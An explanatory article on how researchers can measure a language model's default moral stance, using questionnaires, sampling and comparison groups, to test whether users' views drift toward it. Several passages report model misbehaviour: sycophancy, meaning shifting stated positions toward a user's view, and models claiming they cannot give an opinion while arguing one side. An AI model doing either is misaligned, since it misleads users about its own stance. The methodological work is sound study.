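# Measuring a language model's default moral stance to test whether users drift toward it

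## Why a test for drift needs the model's own position

Many people use chatbots built on large language models to talk through moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how much money to give away or what to think about euthanasia. People who do this often may drift toward the chatbot's own moral position. To test for this, researchers need to measure the users' positions and the model's position separately.

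Suppose a thousand people each spend an hour revising their moral commitments with the help of the same chatbot. Before and after, they rate their agreement with the statement "The law should let doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average rises from 4.2 to 4.7. Drift is a change like this between a measurement taken before using a model and one taken after. Did the chatbot pull these people toward its own position?

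The half-point change alone doesn't show whether the chatbot pulled people toward its own position. People who think about a question for an hour may change their minds without any help. A court case may have been in the news that week. Some people never had a settled view and tick a different box the second time. A comparison group that spends the hour reflecting without a chatbot controls for most of these explanations. If that group stays at 4.2, the chatbot probably caused the change. But the change may still not be toward the chatbot's own position, because it might have listed considerations that happened to favour assisted dying while its own answers to the same question average 3.

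Whether the half-point shift in the users' average, from 4.2 to 4.7, is toward the model or away from it depends on the model's own position. If the model is at 6, the gap shrank from 1.8 points to 1.3. If it is at 3, the gap grew from 1.2 points to 1.7. Users can also drift toward the model without changing the average. With the model at 4.2, users who began at 2 might move up while users who began at 6 move down, and the two movements would cancel.

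A shrinking gap between users and the model on one question is weak evidence of drift toward the model, because users who move at all must move up or down the scale, and either could be toward the model by chance. Coincidence is less plausible if users also move toward the model on twenty other questions, whether that means moving up or down. Movement toward the model would not by itself show that anything had gone wrong, since good arguments might lead people there anyway.

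### The facilitator problem

These thousand people are attempting what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

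Someone may hold the principle that doctors must never intentionally end a life, but also judge that it would be wrong to refuse a particular dying patient who is in severe pain and has repeatedly asked for help dying. They can resolve this conflict by adding an exception to the principle, or by keeping the principle and concluding that their judgment came from pity and was mistaken.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes reflective equilibrium as a back-and-forth process in which no component has absolute priority. The person first discards judgments made in haste, under duress or out of self-interest, then looks for principles that unify the remaining ones. The equilibrium becomes "wide" rather than "narrow" when the person also tests these judgments and principles against background theories from fields such as psychology and social science. When a conflict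 turns up, the person revises whatever seems less likely to be true on due consideration, as the reference article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. The outcome therefore depends on what seems plausible to that person at that moment, and a conversation partner can affect this a good deal.

One way is by choosing what the person considers. Rawls's standard for wide equilibrium, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires people to consider every description their judgments might plausibly fit and all the relevant philosophical arguments. Nobody can do that in an hour, so somebody has to pick three or four, and in a conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot does much of the picking.

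A facilitator can also influence the person through background theories. Brophy's examples are a theory of framing effects (the finding that wording alone can change people's judgments), which might lower a person's trust in an intuition, and a theory of autonomy, which might strengthen a principle. In the assisted-dying case, a facilitator who brings up framing effects right after the person describes the suffering patient casts doubt on the judgment about that patient. If the facilitator instead asks at that moment whether the person really means "never", the doubt falls on the principle. Neither facilitator has expressed a view on assisted dying, and in both cases the person ends up with a coherent set of commitments and can sincerely report having chosen it.

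This is the facilitator problem. Whoever helps with the revision influences which commitment the person gives up, and that influence can't be detected from the coherence of the result. The problem is worse if, as critics of reflective equilibrium have long argued, different sets of moral beliefs can be equally coherent. Defenders reply, in Brophy's summary, that people can still compare such sets on explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the facts, much as scientists compare theories. That may be right for a philosopher who has years to make the comparison, but someone in a single conversation could probably reach any of several coherent sets of beliefs, and a small nudge could decide which.

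A facilitator helps people by raising considerations they had missed, so none of this makes facilitation illegitimate. The concern is a consistent lean across many conversations. To look for one, researchers need to know which way the facilitator leans.

### Where a model's answers come from

When the facilitator is a chatbot, explaining what it means to measure its position requires a few technical terms.

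In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Brophy notes that it also absorbs patterns that reflect human values and biases, including contradictory ones. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Usually people then rank alternative outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Some developers also write principles for the model to follow, but high-level principles don't determine where it will fall on a seven-point scale about assisted dying, so researchers need to ask it.

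A model's input is called the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt includes the user's message, the conversation so far, and often a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company running the service places before the conversation. Users normally do not see these instructions. The same model may answer a moral question differently under different system prompts.

The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model's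 next token must be either "agree", with probability 0.6, or "disagree", with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 it answers "agree" 60% of the time, at 0.5 about 69%, and at 2 about 55%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers "agree" almost every time, and a researcher who tested only that setting would miss how close the two probabilities were. Because each answer is a single draw, measuring a model's position means asking repeatedly under stated settings.

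### The precedent in psychotherapy

Researchers faced a version of this problem with human facilitators in the early 1950s, when psychotherapists commonly held that they should keep their own values out of treatment. *An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy* (Dragan, 1974) calls this an "aseptic" attempt to avoid contaminating the client. But in 1953 the American Psychological Association declared that psychologists' values directly influence the directions their clients take.

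In Rosenthal's *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), twelve psychiatric patients took four tests before and after therapy, and their therapists took two of them. Patients who improved moved toward their therapists on some moral values, while those who did not improve tended to move away.

Rosenthal could not have seen this pattern without the therapists' scores. If some patients move toward their therapists and others move away, the group average can stay the same. The therapists' scores also differed, so moving toward the therapist could mean a different direction for each patient.

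The study is still weak evidence for a general pull. Splitting twelve patients by outcome leaves very few in each group, the movement appeared on only some values, and a before-and-after comparison of treated patients cannot show what would have happened without treatment. If therapists judge who has improved, they may also see improvement in patients who have come to sound like them. Dragan reports that independent judges made the ratings in Rosenthal's study. This helps but may not remove the problem. Dragan also argues that every school of therapy has its own definition of good adjustment, and judges trained in the same tradition as the therapists could share it.

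The worry about ratings applies with more force to a study by Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer (1967), because the therapists rated their own clients' improvement. According to Shotland's summary in *Client Attrition During Psychotherapy as It Relates to the Value Structure* (1969), therapists were closer in values to their own clients than to clients paired with them at random, and closer to the clients they rated "most improved" than to those they rated "least improved". Shotland concludes that similarity of values influences the rating, but the correlation could also arise because real improvement brings values closer together.

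Therapists and their clients can also have similar values without anyone having changed. In Shotland's study at Michigan State University's counselling centre, 37 students ranked two lists of twelve values after their first interview. The centre then paired clients with therapists mainly by who was available, so there was little deliberate matching. Fifteen students never came back after that interview, ten stopped within five visits, and twelve stayed for six to eighteen. Shotland interprets the results as showing that clients whose values differed from their therapist's or interviewer's were more likely to leave. If so, a researcher who looked only at the clients still in therapy would find them similar to their therapists even if no one's values had changed.

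*Completed Psychotherapies* (Bondy, 1969) describes an earlier comparison in which clients who stayed for three or more hours ranked desirable ways of behaving similarly to their counsellors. For clients who left sooner, the correlation was not significant. Bondy suggests that counsellors may communicate their values early on. But clients whose rankings differed from their counsellors' may have left early, which would explain the result at least as well. A chatbot study would have the same problem, because users who dislike a model's answers can close the window.

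How therapists would pass on their values is also unclear. Bondy took twelve random five-minute segments from recordings of each of 35 completed therapies and had raters score every therapist statement for two values, responsibility and trustfulness. The raters agreed closely, but the values therapists communicated were unrelated to the outcome, measured by changes on a standard personality questionnaire. Bondy studied only two values and did not measure whether the clients' own values changed, so the result is weak evidence against Rosenthal. It does suggest that looking for value-laden statements may be the wrong way to detect influence. Dragan points to subtler routes, citing an analysis of Carl Rogers's recorded interviews that concluded Rogers unwittingly rewarded clients for certain kinds of talk. Dragan also suggests that when a counsellor withholds a view, the client may adopt whatever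 view the counsellor seems to hold, even if that impression is wrong.

Reviewers differ on how much this literature shows. Dragan treats "convergence", patients' tendency to take on their therapists' values, as confirmed by research. Bondy is more careful, noting how little data there was and citing critics of the main value questionnaires, who found one of them too abstract and cumbersome to use well. The questionnaires were also noisy. Shotland gives a test-retest reliability of 0.65 over three weeks for the value rankings, so people's answers shifted a fair amount with no treatment in between. Such noise can look like convergence, because people with extreme first scores tend to score nearer the middle the second time, which brings them closer to any facilitator whose own score is near the middle.

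The 1996 review *Values in Psychotherapy* reported that good outcomes are associated with patients and therapists having similar, but not identical, values. This association doesn't show whether patients' values move toward their therapists'.

### Three steps

Drift is easier to test for with chatbots than with therapists. Welkowitz and colleagues found that therapists do not share one set of values, so patients who drifted toward their therapists' values would move in different directions. A single chatbot can talk to millions of people, and if it shifts their views at all, it may shift most of them toward the same position. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), clinical researchers start from how therapists' values enter the clinic and then measure the values that language models express.

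The test has three steps:

1. **Measure the facilitator.** Researchers put the moral questions to the model themselves, with no user's opinion in the prompt, and repeat them often enough to average out the sampling. The system prompt and temperature should match what users will get. It is best to do this before any user starts. Shotland's therapists filled in their value scales only after all the therapy had ended, by which time a client could in principle have influenced them.
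2. **Measure the users before and after.** They answer the same questions both times, and so does a comparison group that reflects without the model. Researchers should follow up the people who quit partway, or the remaining users may look more like the model just because the others left.
3. **Compare directions.** The gap between the users' starting answers and the model's answers gives one direction across all the questions, and the users' change gives another. If the model pulls people toward its position, the two should line up more closely for its users than for the comparison group.

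## What counts as a model's default moral stance

A model's default moral stance is the distribution of moral positions and priorities that it expresses in a specified configuration when the user has not signalled a view. The configuration consists of the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting (how much the model works through a question before it answers), sampling temperature, language and date.

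Let *P*(*a* | *q*, *c*) be the probability that configuration *c* expresses position *a* when a neutral user asks it question *q*. The configuration's default stance is the set of these probabilities for all the moral questions under study. Researchers estimate them by asking each question many times in fresh conversations and counting how many replies express each position.

The definition uses a distribution because an average can describe a position that the model never takes. On the seven-point question about assisted dying, a model that always answers 4 has the same average as one that answers 2 half the time and 6 the other half, but users of the second model never get a 4.

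The stance is also something a model "expresses", a word that leaves open whether the model believes anything. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) write of values "manifested in" models because they worry that talk of models "having" values encourages people to think of them as human-like. A test for drift doesn't need to assume that a model holds the values it expresses, since users see only its replies.

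Measuring the model only when the user has signalled no view excludes sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its stated position toward the user's expressed view. If researchers measured the model's stance after users had given their opinions, the result would partly reflect those opinions. The model's views and the users' views would then look similar even if the model had changed nobody's mind.

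### Four components

A stance on assisted dying could include any of the following.

| Component | What a researcher might find |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | The model rates a law allowing assisted dying 5 or 6 out of 7 in most replies |
| Priorities among values | When relieving suffering conflicts with protecting life, it usually puts relief first |
| Leaning toward a moral theory | It tends to judge acts by their results, even when they break a rule |
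| Considerations it brings up | It mentions the patient's autonomy in 95 of 100 replies and pressure on disabled people in 20 |

Two models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Both might favour legalisation, one because it gives weight to suffering and the other because it treats personal choice as decisive. A user who already favoured legalisation could talk to either model and keep that verdict but adopt different reasons for it, which might matter when the user next thinks about an issue such as compulsory vaccination. A study that recorded only verdicts would miss this change in reasons.

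*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses three questionnaires that cover some of these components. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has six questions on each of five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), so it comes closest to measuring priorities. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale uses nine statements to measure agreement with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. FactualDilemmas uses scenarios to test for both utilitarianism and deontology, the theory that some duties hold even when breaking them would lead to better results. None of the three can show which considerations a model would raise unprompted, because each questionnaire supplies them.

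### Views on request and assigned personas

A model's default moral stance is what it writes when a user asks about a moral issue, such as assisted dying, without requesting a particular side. The same model can write equally strong cases for banning assisted dying and for allowing it, but those essays show what it can argue on request, not its default.

Telling a model to play a character also shifts its views away from its default, sometimes by a lot. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven openly available models complete the Political Compass Test while impersonating 200,000 invented people, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". The test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. It gives an economic score from left (−10)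 to right (10) and a social score from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10). The models also took the test with no persona, which gave each one a reference position.

When the descriptions included no political label, most personas stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. Depending on the model, personas landed an average of 0.8 to 1.6 points from the centre of that model's scores, though a few landed much further away. The scores covered between 14% and 35% of the map for the smaller models and up to 49% for the larger ones.

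The researchers then added "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every description. The table gives the average change in the economic and social scores for four of the models, compared with the same personas without the label.

| Model | "Left-libertarian" label | "Right-authoritarian" label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83, −0.40 | +1.59, +1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77, −2.35 | +5.55, +6.88 |
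| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74, −0.95 | +4.52, +3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02, −1.90 | +4.67, +7.18 |

The right-authoritarian label had a bigger effect on most models than the left-libertarian label, probably in part because they started out left-libertarian. The smaller Qwen model moved to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian, so a researcher can't assume that a persona instruction shifts a model in the direction it describes.

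Moral instructions also shift political scores. Yuan and colleagues told twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to endorse or reject a moral value, and then gave them the same test. When told to endorse care, models scored on average 5.8 points further left and 3.7 points more libertarian than when told to reject it. When told to endorse authority, they scored on average 2.9 points further right and 6.8 points more authoritarian than when told to reject it. These figures compare two opposite instructions, so they don't show how far either one moved a model from its default.

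The results also depended on whose outlook the prompt described. When the prompt described the moral outlook as the model's own, an outlook that endorsed utilitarianism instead of rejecting it moved the models 2.4 points right and 2.0 points toward authoritarian. The shifts grew to 3.5 and 4.6 points when the prompt asked the model to pick the answer most likely to appeal to a voter with that outlook. A prompt like the second measures the model's picture of other people, so reporting the result as the model's own stance would be a mistake.

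### Is there anything to measure?

If a few words can move a model seven points on a twenty-point scale, perhaps it has no position of its own. Röttger and colleagues trace this objection to Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who were writing about base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model continues the start of a sermon like a preacher and the start of a party manifesto like a politician. On this account, a chatbot can play many characters, and a questionnaire only shows which one the prompt happened to call up.

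Röttger and colleagues reply that nearly all the models people talk to have had further training toward particular human preferences. This alignment training sets default positions and behaviours, so it makes sense to ask what they are. Their own results fall between the two views. On some propositions a model gave the same opinion however they prompted it, while on others prompting was more like drawing from a wide range of opinions. They ran their experiments in January 2024 and thought it plausible that more thorough alignment would make later models more stable.

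Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for a drift test. Even if every reply is role play, a character still appears when nobody has asked for one, and if a million people consult it about assisted dying, their views could shift toward the ones it expresses. The role-play view is a reason not to infer from this character how the model will behave under another prompt. It also implies that a model can have a default to a greater or lesser degree, which has to be checked for each question. If trivial changes to a neutral prompt move the answer from 2 to 6, the default on that question is so spread out that users could hardly move toward it.

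A harder problem is that real users usually reveal something about themselves. They mention that they are nurses, or that their father is dying, and the model may respond to those details. The modest average distances that Bernardelle and colleagues found are mildly reassuring, because their models had to play the athletics coach, which probably affects the answers more than talking to one would. But the study tested only forced choices in English, and the few personas with extreme scores show that some details can change the answers a lot.

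Because of this sensitivity, Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make local claims about a model's values instead of global ones. For example, instead of saying that a model supports assisted dying, researchers might report that in the first week of November, this version, with the app's standard system prompt and settings, supported legalisation in 78 of 100 English replies to people who asked for advice and gave no opinion. They also recommend matching the test to how people are likely to use the model, and checking how much the result changes when the details of the test change.

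A claim about the model's stance in one setting is enough to test for drift if participants used the model in that setting. A broader claim would add little, since participants can only be influenced by the system they used.

### What developers intend

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing the behaviour they want from their models. If alignment training sets a model's moral defaults, these documents might show what those defaults are.

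In *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They want Claude to be even-handed by default on political and social topics and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Where there is no moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. If asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints. It should give weight to moral intuitions, including ones that no theory neatly explains, and should not adopt a fixed ethical framework.

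That last instruction is a position on how to do ethics. It resembles reflective equilibrium, in which a judgment about a case can outweigh a principle. A strict utilitarian might tell a user to discard an intuition that the theory can't explain, whereas a model following the constitution would probably treat the intuition as evidence. So a model could decline to favour any moral theory and still encourage one way of resolving conflicts between principles and intuitions about cases.

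The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises the company's guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to 林's Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing at a user's preferences.

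*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage relevant to moral advice. OpenAI wants the model to consider how people would react if they learned something new, noticed a consequence they had missed or had more time to think. The model may raise such points to help the user reflect, but it should not substitute its own judgment for theirs. This rules out pressing a verdict on the user, but the model still decides which consequences the user has overlooked, and those choices could consistently favor one moral view.

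Neither document can replace measuring how a model behaves. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and they wrote it for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, not for every specialised one. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec.

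The documents are more useful as predictions of how a model will behave. Both suggest that a model should rarely volunteer a verdict on a contested question to a neutral user. If researchers found a model doing so in most conversations, they would learn about its default stance and also have evidence that its training had not produced the intended behavior.

### Hard cases

A model can decline to answer in several ways. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass propositions and the answer options without telling them to pick one. Four models never picked one, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. They read 100 of these non-answers. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. The model argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22. In at least 17, therefore, the model said it could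 not express an opinion but still argued for one side.

Under the definition, "declines" is a position in the distribution, with its own probability. Scoring it as a 4 would turn a missing verdict into a moderate one, and leaving it out would base the result on the few replies in which the model did pick a side. Forcing an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Röttger and colleagues argue that the side a model picks when forced is poor evidence about it if it would not otherwise pick one. A model that declines in 98 of 100 replies to a question has no default verdict on that question for users to drift toward, though it may still favour some considerations over others by default.

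**The model splits evenly.** Suppose it supports legalisation in 50 of 100 replies and opposes it in the other 50. Its stance is the even split, which differs from a settled view that the arguments balance. Half the users read a case for legalisation and half read a case against it, so shifts in their opinions could cancel out. A study would therefore have to record which answer each person received. It would also need many samples, because the margin of error with 100 replies is about ten percentage points either way, and an apparent even split could really be 58 to 42.

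**A model can stay neutral in its verdicts but keep raising the same considerations.** For example, it might never take a side on assisted dying but mention autonomy in nearly every reply and pressure on disabled people in one out of five. This is a clear case of the facilitator problem, and a survey of verdicts would miss it. These frequencies are part of the default stance, and researchers can estimate them by having readers code a large sample of replies. Calling the frequencies biased would require a further argument about how often each consideration deserves a mention, and people who disagree about assisted dying will probably disagree about that too. A drift test doesn't need that argument, because it can measure whether users give autonomy more weight after using the model than a comparison group does.

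**The product differs from the bare model.** Researchers often test models through an API, the interface that lets software send prompts directly, while participants use an app with its own system prompt and sometimes a different model. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but left API access unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Anyone who tested GPT-5.5 through the API the next day was measuring a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose. Companies that build on a model can also change its defaults. Askell and colleagues think Claude should generally accommodate companies that want something other than political even-handedness, within limits.

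Memory makes this harder, because a user may have signalled a view months ago. Newsroom America reports that the new Model Spec has a section on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises its advice as using such information silently or naturally where possible. Someone who told the chatbot in March that their church opposes assisted dying might get a different reply in November and not know why. The default stance is the one the product expresses on a fresh account with nothing stored. Participants with long histories may be getting a different stance, so a study should either give everyone a fresh account or separately measure the replies that users with stored histories receive.

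**The model changes during the study.** On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its responses more concise and less flattering. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, the update reached users on the Free and Go plans and those who weren't signed in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, but subscribers who hit their message limit could be switched to a model that had received the update. A participant on Plus could therefore have started a conversation about euthanasia with one configuration and finished it with another, both called GPT-6.

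OpenAI described this as a change of style, and it may not have changed the moral stance. Researchers can check by repeating their measurement after every update, provided they recorded the date, plan and model for each conversation. If the distributions from before and after an update match to within sampling error, they can reasonably pool the participants. If not, they should compare each participant with the configuration that person used.

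## Profiling a model with moral and political questionnaires

One way to measure a language model's moral or political stance is to give it a survey that psychologists or political scientists wrote for people, and score its answers as they would score a person's. The resulting scores make up the model's questionnaire profile.

Three studies from 2023 established this method. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that models assigned to a survey's answer options with the answers of human respondents, according to Libovický's overview of earlier work in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026). *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3 and PaLM, early models from OpenAI and Google, each question of a moral questionnaire 50 times, kept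 the most common answer and compared the scores with those of several human groups. Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models about 1,400 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Shi and Scherrer (2024) summarise their study in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*.

### The instruments and their scoring

| Instrument | What the respondent does | What the scoring produces |
|---|---|---|
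| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) | Rates the relevance of 15 considerations and agreement with 15 statements, on six-point scales | Five scores, one per moral foundation |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) | Rates how similar they are to each of 40 briefly described people, from 1 to 6 | Ten value scores |
| Political Compass Test | Agrees or disagrees with 62 propositions, with no neutral option | An economic score and a social score |
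| World Values Survey | Answers an interviewer's questions, mostly on scales of up to ten points | One score per question |
| MoralChoice | Picks one of two actions in each of 1,367 scenarios | How often the respondent picks each action |

The MFQ rests on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions draw on a few separate concerns. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. American liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to weight all five more evenly. Each foundation's score is the sum or average of the answers to its six items. Some recent studies use the MFQ-2, which has 36 statements and replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Others use the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in which respondents rate how wrong small offences are, such as an employee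 joking with competitors about the company's bad year.

The PVQ measures the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces its answer scale, which runs from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence (concern for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature) tend to go together, while values on opposite sides conflict. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gives the example of benevolence and achievement. The circle has two axes: openness to change versus conservation, and concern for others versus self-enhancement. Someone who ranks self-direction far above tradition will probably be more open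 to assisted dying, but the PVQ measures only how people prioritise values and has no questions about specific issues like this one.

Because the theory is about priorities, PVQ scoring removes differences in how high people's ratings tend to be overall. The centred score for a value is *v* − *m*, where *v* is the respondent's average rating of the items for that value and *m* is their average over all the items. Someone who averages 4 on the power items and 5 overall gets −1 for power, as does someone who averages 3 on the power items and 4 overall. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) scores 959 Americans this way on a 57-item version, which divides the circle into 19 values.

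The Political Compass Test is the weakest of the five. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the test's creators have published little about how they developed the propositions or whom they tested them on. Some propositions, such as one about astrology, have nothing to do with politics, and others have loaded wording.

The World Values Survey has much better documentation and has run since 1981, but it has no standard set of moral scores, so researchers build their own. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) rescales each answer to between 0 and 1 and averages the answers into Schwartz's ten values. On a question about the importance of friends, "very important" counts as 1.00 and "rather important" as 0.66. The paper used five language models to label which values each question measures, and all five labeled the friendship question as stimulation and conformity.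 Neither value obviously fits that question, so a conformity score built this way may not mean the same as one from the PVQ.

The MoralChoice questionnaire consists of scenarios. In one, the respondent's mother is terminally ill and in constant pain. She asks for help to end her life, and the respondent can help or refuse. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reports that this is one of 680 scenarios on which human annotators had no agreed answer, and that they largely agreed on the other 687. Only the ambiguous scenarios are much use in a drift test, since most users will already agree with the model about the clear ones.

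Scherrer and colleagues presented each scenario in six forms, using three phrasings and both orders of the two actions. They measured certainty and consistency separately. Certainty is how reliably a model picks the same action when given the same form again, and consistency is how well its choices agree across the forms. A model that always picks the first action listed is certain but inconsistent. In May 2023, most of the 28 models had no clear preference in the ambiguous scenarios. A few large proprietary models did have clear preferences, and these were similar.

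### From raw answers to a profile

The following example uses an invented model and real data from 1,282 Norwegians who took a Norwegian version of the MFQ. Andersen and Dichas (2026) also gave this version to six openly available models in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. Ratings run from 1 to 6, so the sum for each foundation runs from 6 to 36.

1. **Ask repeatedly.** The researcher asks how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone suffered emotionally, ten times in fresh conversations. The model gives eight 5s and two 6s, an average of 5.2.
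2. **Reverse the scale.** The researcher asks ten more times with the labels the other way round, so that 1 means "extremely relevant". The model gives eight 2s and two 3s, an average of 2.2. Subtracting this from 7 puts it back on the original scale, at 4.8. The same subtraction works in questionnaires where some statements express the opposite view.
3. **Average and add up.** The midpoint of 5.2 and 4.8 is 5.0. The other five care questions come out at 5.5, 4.8, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.1, so the care score is 31.0.
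4. **Look at the spread.** The first ten ratings have a standard deviation of 0.42, which gives their average a standard error of 0.13. The gap between the two scale directions is 0.4, about three times as large. Asking a thousand times would shrink the standard error and leave the gap where it was.
5. **Centre the scores.** MFQ scoring does not normally include this step, but it shows the model's priorities. The model's five scores average 25.0, so care becomes +6.0. The Norwegians' average is 23.5.
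6. **Compare with people.** Dividing each difference by the standard deviation among the Norwegians shows how unusual the model's score would be for a person.

| Foundation | Model | Norwegians, mean (SD) | Difference in SDs | Model, centred | Norwegians, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.0 | 26.7 (4.2) | +1.0 | +6.0 | +3.2 |
| Fairness | 32.0 | 27.0 (3.8) | +1.3 | +7.0 | +3.5 |
| Loyalty | 22.0 | 21.6 (4.6) | +0.1 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
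| Authority | 22.0 | 22.0 (4.5) | 0.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Purity | 18.0 | 20.0 (5.0) | −0.4 | −7.0 | −3.5 |

The model's authority score equals the average Norwegian's, but authority is a lower priority for the model because its care and fairness scores are so high. Users who start rating care and fairness higher could therefore move toward the model's lower priority for authority without changing any answers about authority. Researchers should decide before seeing the data whether to test for drift in raw scores or in priorities, since the two can give different results.

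Andersen and Dichas combine the five differences into one number using the squared Mahalanobis distance, *d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**), where **x** holds the model's five scores, **μ** the human averages, and **Σ** the human variances and covariances. The formula accounts for correlations between people's scores. Among the Norwegians, for example, care and fairness have a correlation of 0.61. On those two foundations alone, a model one standard deviation above the average on both has a *d*² of 1.2. A model one standard deviation above on care and one below on fairness has a *d*² of 5.1, because few people have that combination.

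Among the real models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegians on each, and was close to them on the other three foundations. Its *d*² was 3.65. The individual Norwegians' *d*² must average about 5, because with five scores the formula always gives that average for the sample it is based on. Gemma 4 was therefore closer to the average Norwegian than a typical Norwegian is. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was somewhat further away, with a *d*² of 6.26, partly because it scored 26.7 on purity. Gemma 4's *d*² changed considerably with the direction of the scale, from 5.42 with the ordinary scale to 2.80 with the reversed one.

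Andersen and Dichas could read the model's probability for each digit from 1 to 6 and compute the average directly, so they did not need repeated samples. Developers of commercial models often hide these probabilities, in which case researchers have to sample.

Two of the 32 questions are attention checks with an expected answer, and three of the six models failed them. One of the three gave nearly the same digit to every question. All three still had average scores close to the human ones, because answers that hardly vary tend to land near the middle of the human range. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that these models' moral views were typical of Norwegians.

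### What recent studies have found

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to 15 models without a persona, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1. They used a scale from 0 to 5 and averaged the six answers for each foundation.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
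|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| Average of all 15 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |

Nearly all the models rated care and fairness highest, but by very different margins. GPT-4.1 rated fairness 3.6 points above purity, while GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, rated it 0.4 points above. Users of these two models would therefore have quite different positions to drift toward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, with standard errors of zero. I would disregard these scores, because such round numbers suggest that few of the model's answers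 were usable.

The low temperature also makes these profiles look steadier than they would in ordinary use. In the main part of the study, where the models played characters, repeated ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.

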